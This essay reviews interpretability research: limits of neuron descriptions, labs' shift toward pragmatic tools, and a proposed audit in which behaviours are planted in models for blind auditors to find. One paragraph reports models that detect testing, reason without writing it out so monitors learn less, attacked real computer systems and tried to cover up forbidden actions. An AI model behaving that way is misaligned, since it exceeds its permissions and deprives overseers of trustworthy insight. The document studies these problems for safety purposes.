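The descriptions of BERT's coordinates failed when the text changed, and testingthewaters objects that Goodfire's results may likewise depend on the text its researchers sampled. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what a model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. Explanations can easily fall short of this standard. If a neuron fires on questions about Colorado and makes the model more likely to mention Denver, a person who read the question could have predicted the same thing. The explanation becomes useful when the model does something a reader of the prompt would not expect.

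One suggested test is to invent a small random world, with hidden states and rules for moving between them, then give the model a list of observations from that world and have it predict the next one. The model cannot have memorised the rules, so it must work them out from the prompt. Neuron descriptions based on web pages might label the neurons involved by the topics on which they usually fire, and leave out how the model uses them to track a hidden state.

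The objection is strong against any conclusion about behaviour in general, but weaker against some individual results. For example, agents also used the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested as a guide for writing new text. Shone and Dunlap base much of their work on a neuron's output vector, which is the same for every input, though later layers may use it differently from one input to the next.

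No one from Goodfire has replied in the comments on the post, although inneratom-ai asked for criticism from Goodfire in particular. Next, inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate. Cammarata's cautions about that estimate do not address what would happen on unusual text.

### Complete accounts and partial tools

Some researchers still want a complete account of how models work. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking models apart in this way, and lists the worst case as their target. Cammarata, among the most hopeful, describes his improved image classifier as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He thinks researchers can make rapid progress by experimenting directly on neurons instead of first training a second network to untangle them.

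Two of the best-known teams have moved away from seeking full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it could test on current models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work with a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, in which simple steering of the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

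Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to know why.

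These are reasons to want useful results soon, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible or that neuron-level analysis misses more than Goodfire's researchers think. The change does affect which safety claims the teams can support. A partial tool is well suited to finding problems, because each one it finds helps even if it misses others. It can't show that a model has no problems, so developers who rely on partial tools will need other grounds for believing that a model is safe.

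Other researchers doubt that any single way of dividing up a model will be enough. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into the parts their designers gave them. Attention heads, like neurons, can have several unrelated roles, and Sharkey and colleagues think the methods for learning better parts lack a solid theoretical foundation. Lindsey's team is likewise starting to describe models at several levels of abstraction. This may be the safest approach for now, because an error in one description might show up as a disagreement with another. But two methods that both depend on common features, or on the same sample of text, could agree and miss the same rare mechanism.

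To measure what interpretability methods collectively miss, researchers could plant hundreds of behaviours in models, some carried by a few neurons and others spread over thousands. Separate teams of auditors would then search for the behaviours using neurons, learned features or written descriptions, without knowing how many had been planted. The behaviours that no team found would give a first estimate.
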